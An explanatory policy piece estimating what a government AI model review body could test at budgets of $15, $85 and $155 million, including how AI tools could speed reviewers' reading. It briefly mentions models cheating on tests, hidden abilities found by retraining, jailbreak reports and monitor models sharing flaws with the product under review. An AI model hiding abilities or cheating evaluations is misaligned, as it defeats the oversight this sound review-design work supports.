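AI tools might let each reviewer do more. The US patent office introduced AI search tools for its examiners some years ago, and has since run a pilot that sends applicants an automated list of the ten documents most likely to count against their claims. Applicants get the list before an examiner starts work, so they can narrow their claims early. According to Wolf Greenfield, the pilot is voluntary and limited to 1,600 applications through April 2026, about 0.3% of a year's filings.

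None of this has yet shown that software saves much examining time. The wait for a first decision rose in 2025 despite the tools, though it might have risen further without them. The earlier fall in the office's measured faults may not be due to the tools, which were only one of several changes. Applicants who volunteer for a pilot may be unusually willing to amend their claims. To measure the benefit properly, the office would have to give a tool to a random half of its examiners and compare the two groups' hours and missed documents.

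AI testers have more to gain from automated reading, because their tests produce a lot of text. IFP says evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Suppose this reading takes 40% of a 1,220-hour review, and AI does it five times as fast. The review would then take 830 hours, and the same staff could handle 37 releases a year instead of 25. Even if the reading took no time, the rest of the review would still take 730 hours.

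AI is speeding up developers too. If they doubled their releases from 25 to 50 a year, the reviewers' workload would grow by more than a third even with that saving.

AI tools are most useful when a person can quickly confirm what they find. If a tool reports a jailbreak, it can include the prompt, and a tester can try it in a minute. A report that 10,000 pages contain nothing suspicious is much harder to confirm, and the AI agents used in the OpenAI investigation were often unreliable. A reviewer can test a tool by hiding known examples of cheating in the text and counting how many it catches. If it catches 18 of 20, the staff can estimate that it misses about 10% of similar cheating.

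The reviewer should also not use a developer's model to judge that developer's product. The model may fail to detect flaws it shares with the product, and the developer could learn what the reviewer was looking for. A rival's model is better, and a good open-weight model run on the agency's own computers is safer still, even if it is a few months behind the leading models.

### Three budgets

The estimates below assume 25 releases a year and that testers spend half their time on reviews and the rest on building tests and keeping up with the field. At the two lower budgets, each employee costs $450,000 and 60% of staff are testers. The highest budget uses the top of the range from the Federation of American Scientists and treats all 150 technical staff as testers.

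| Yearly budget | Staff | Testing hours for each release | What it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | About 33 | 680 | Records, versions and benchmark scores, plus one risk area in reasonable depth |
| $85 million | About 190 | 3,800 | Four risk areas, safeguards, the developer's security, and repeat tests after release |
| $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million for set-up | 150 technical staff, plus others | 5,100 | The same, plus retraining and internal study of weights on a government site, and tests that use nuclear or other secret data |

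With $15 million, the body could check the records and search properly for cyber capabilities, but it would have to rely on other agencies or the developer for biology, chemistry and loss of control. It should spend more hours on some releases than on others. If it gave 17 of the 25 releases a light check of 100 hours each, it would have about 1,900 hours for each of the other eight, enough to search one area deeply and the others briefly. The president's request of $27 million would raise the average from 680 hours per release to about 1,200.

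With a budget of $85 million, the review body could spend about 900 hours on each risk area, close to what METR spent on its single question at Anthropic. It could inspect each developer's security and record-keeping every year, employ specialists in biology and chemistry, and handle five releases at once. It could also pay for a trial with novices, if the trial started well before the review. It would still have to study model weights on the developer's premises.

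The main benefit of the highest budget, ahead of extra testing time, is that testers would not depend on the developer's computers. They could retrain a model to look for hidden abilities and run classified tests without the developer watching. The Federation of American Scientists expects construction of the secure site to begin only a year or more into the programme, so this work would have to wait. A government starting from $15 million should therefore hire testers first and plan the site in parallel, because experienced testers can do a good deal at the developer's offices and the site would be of little use without them.
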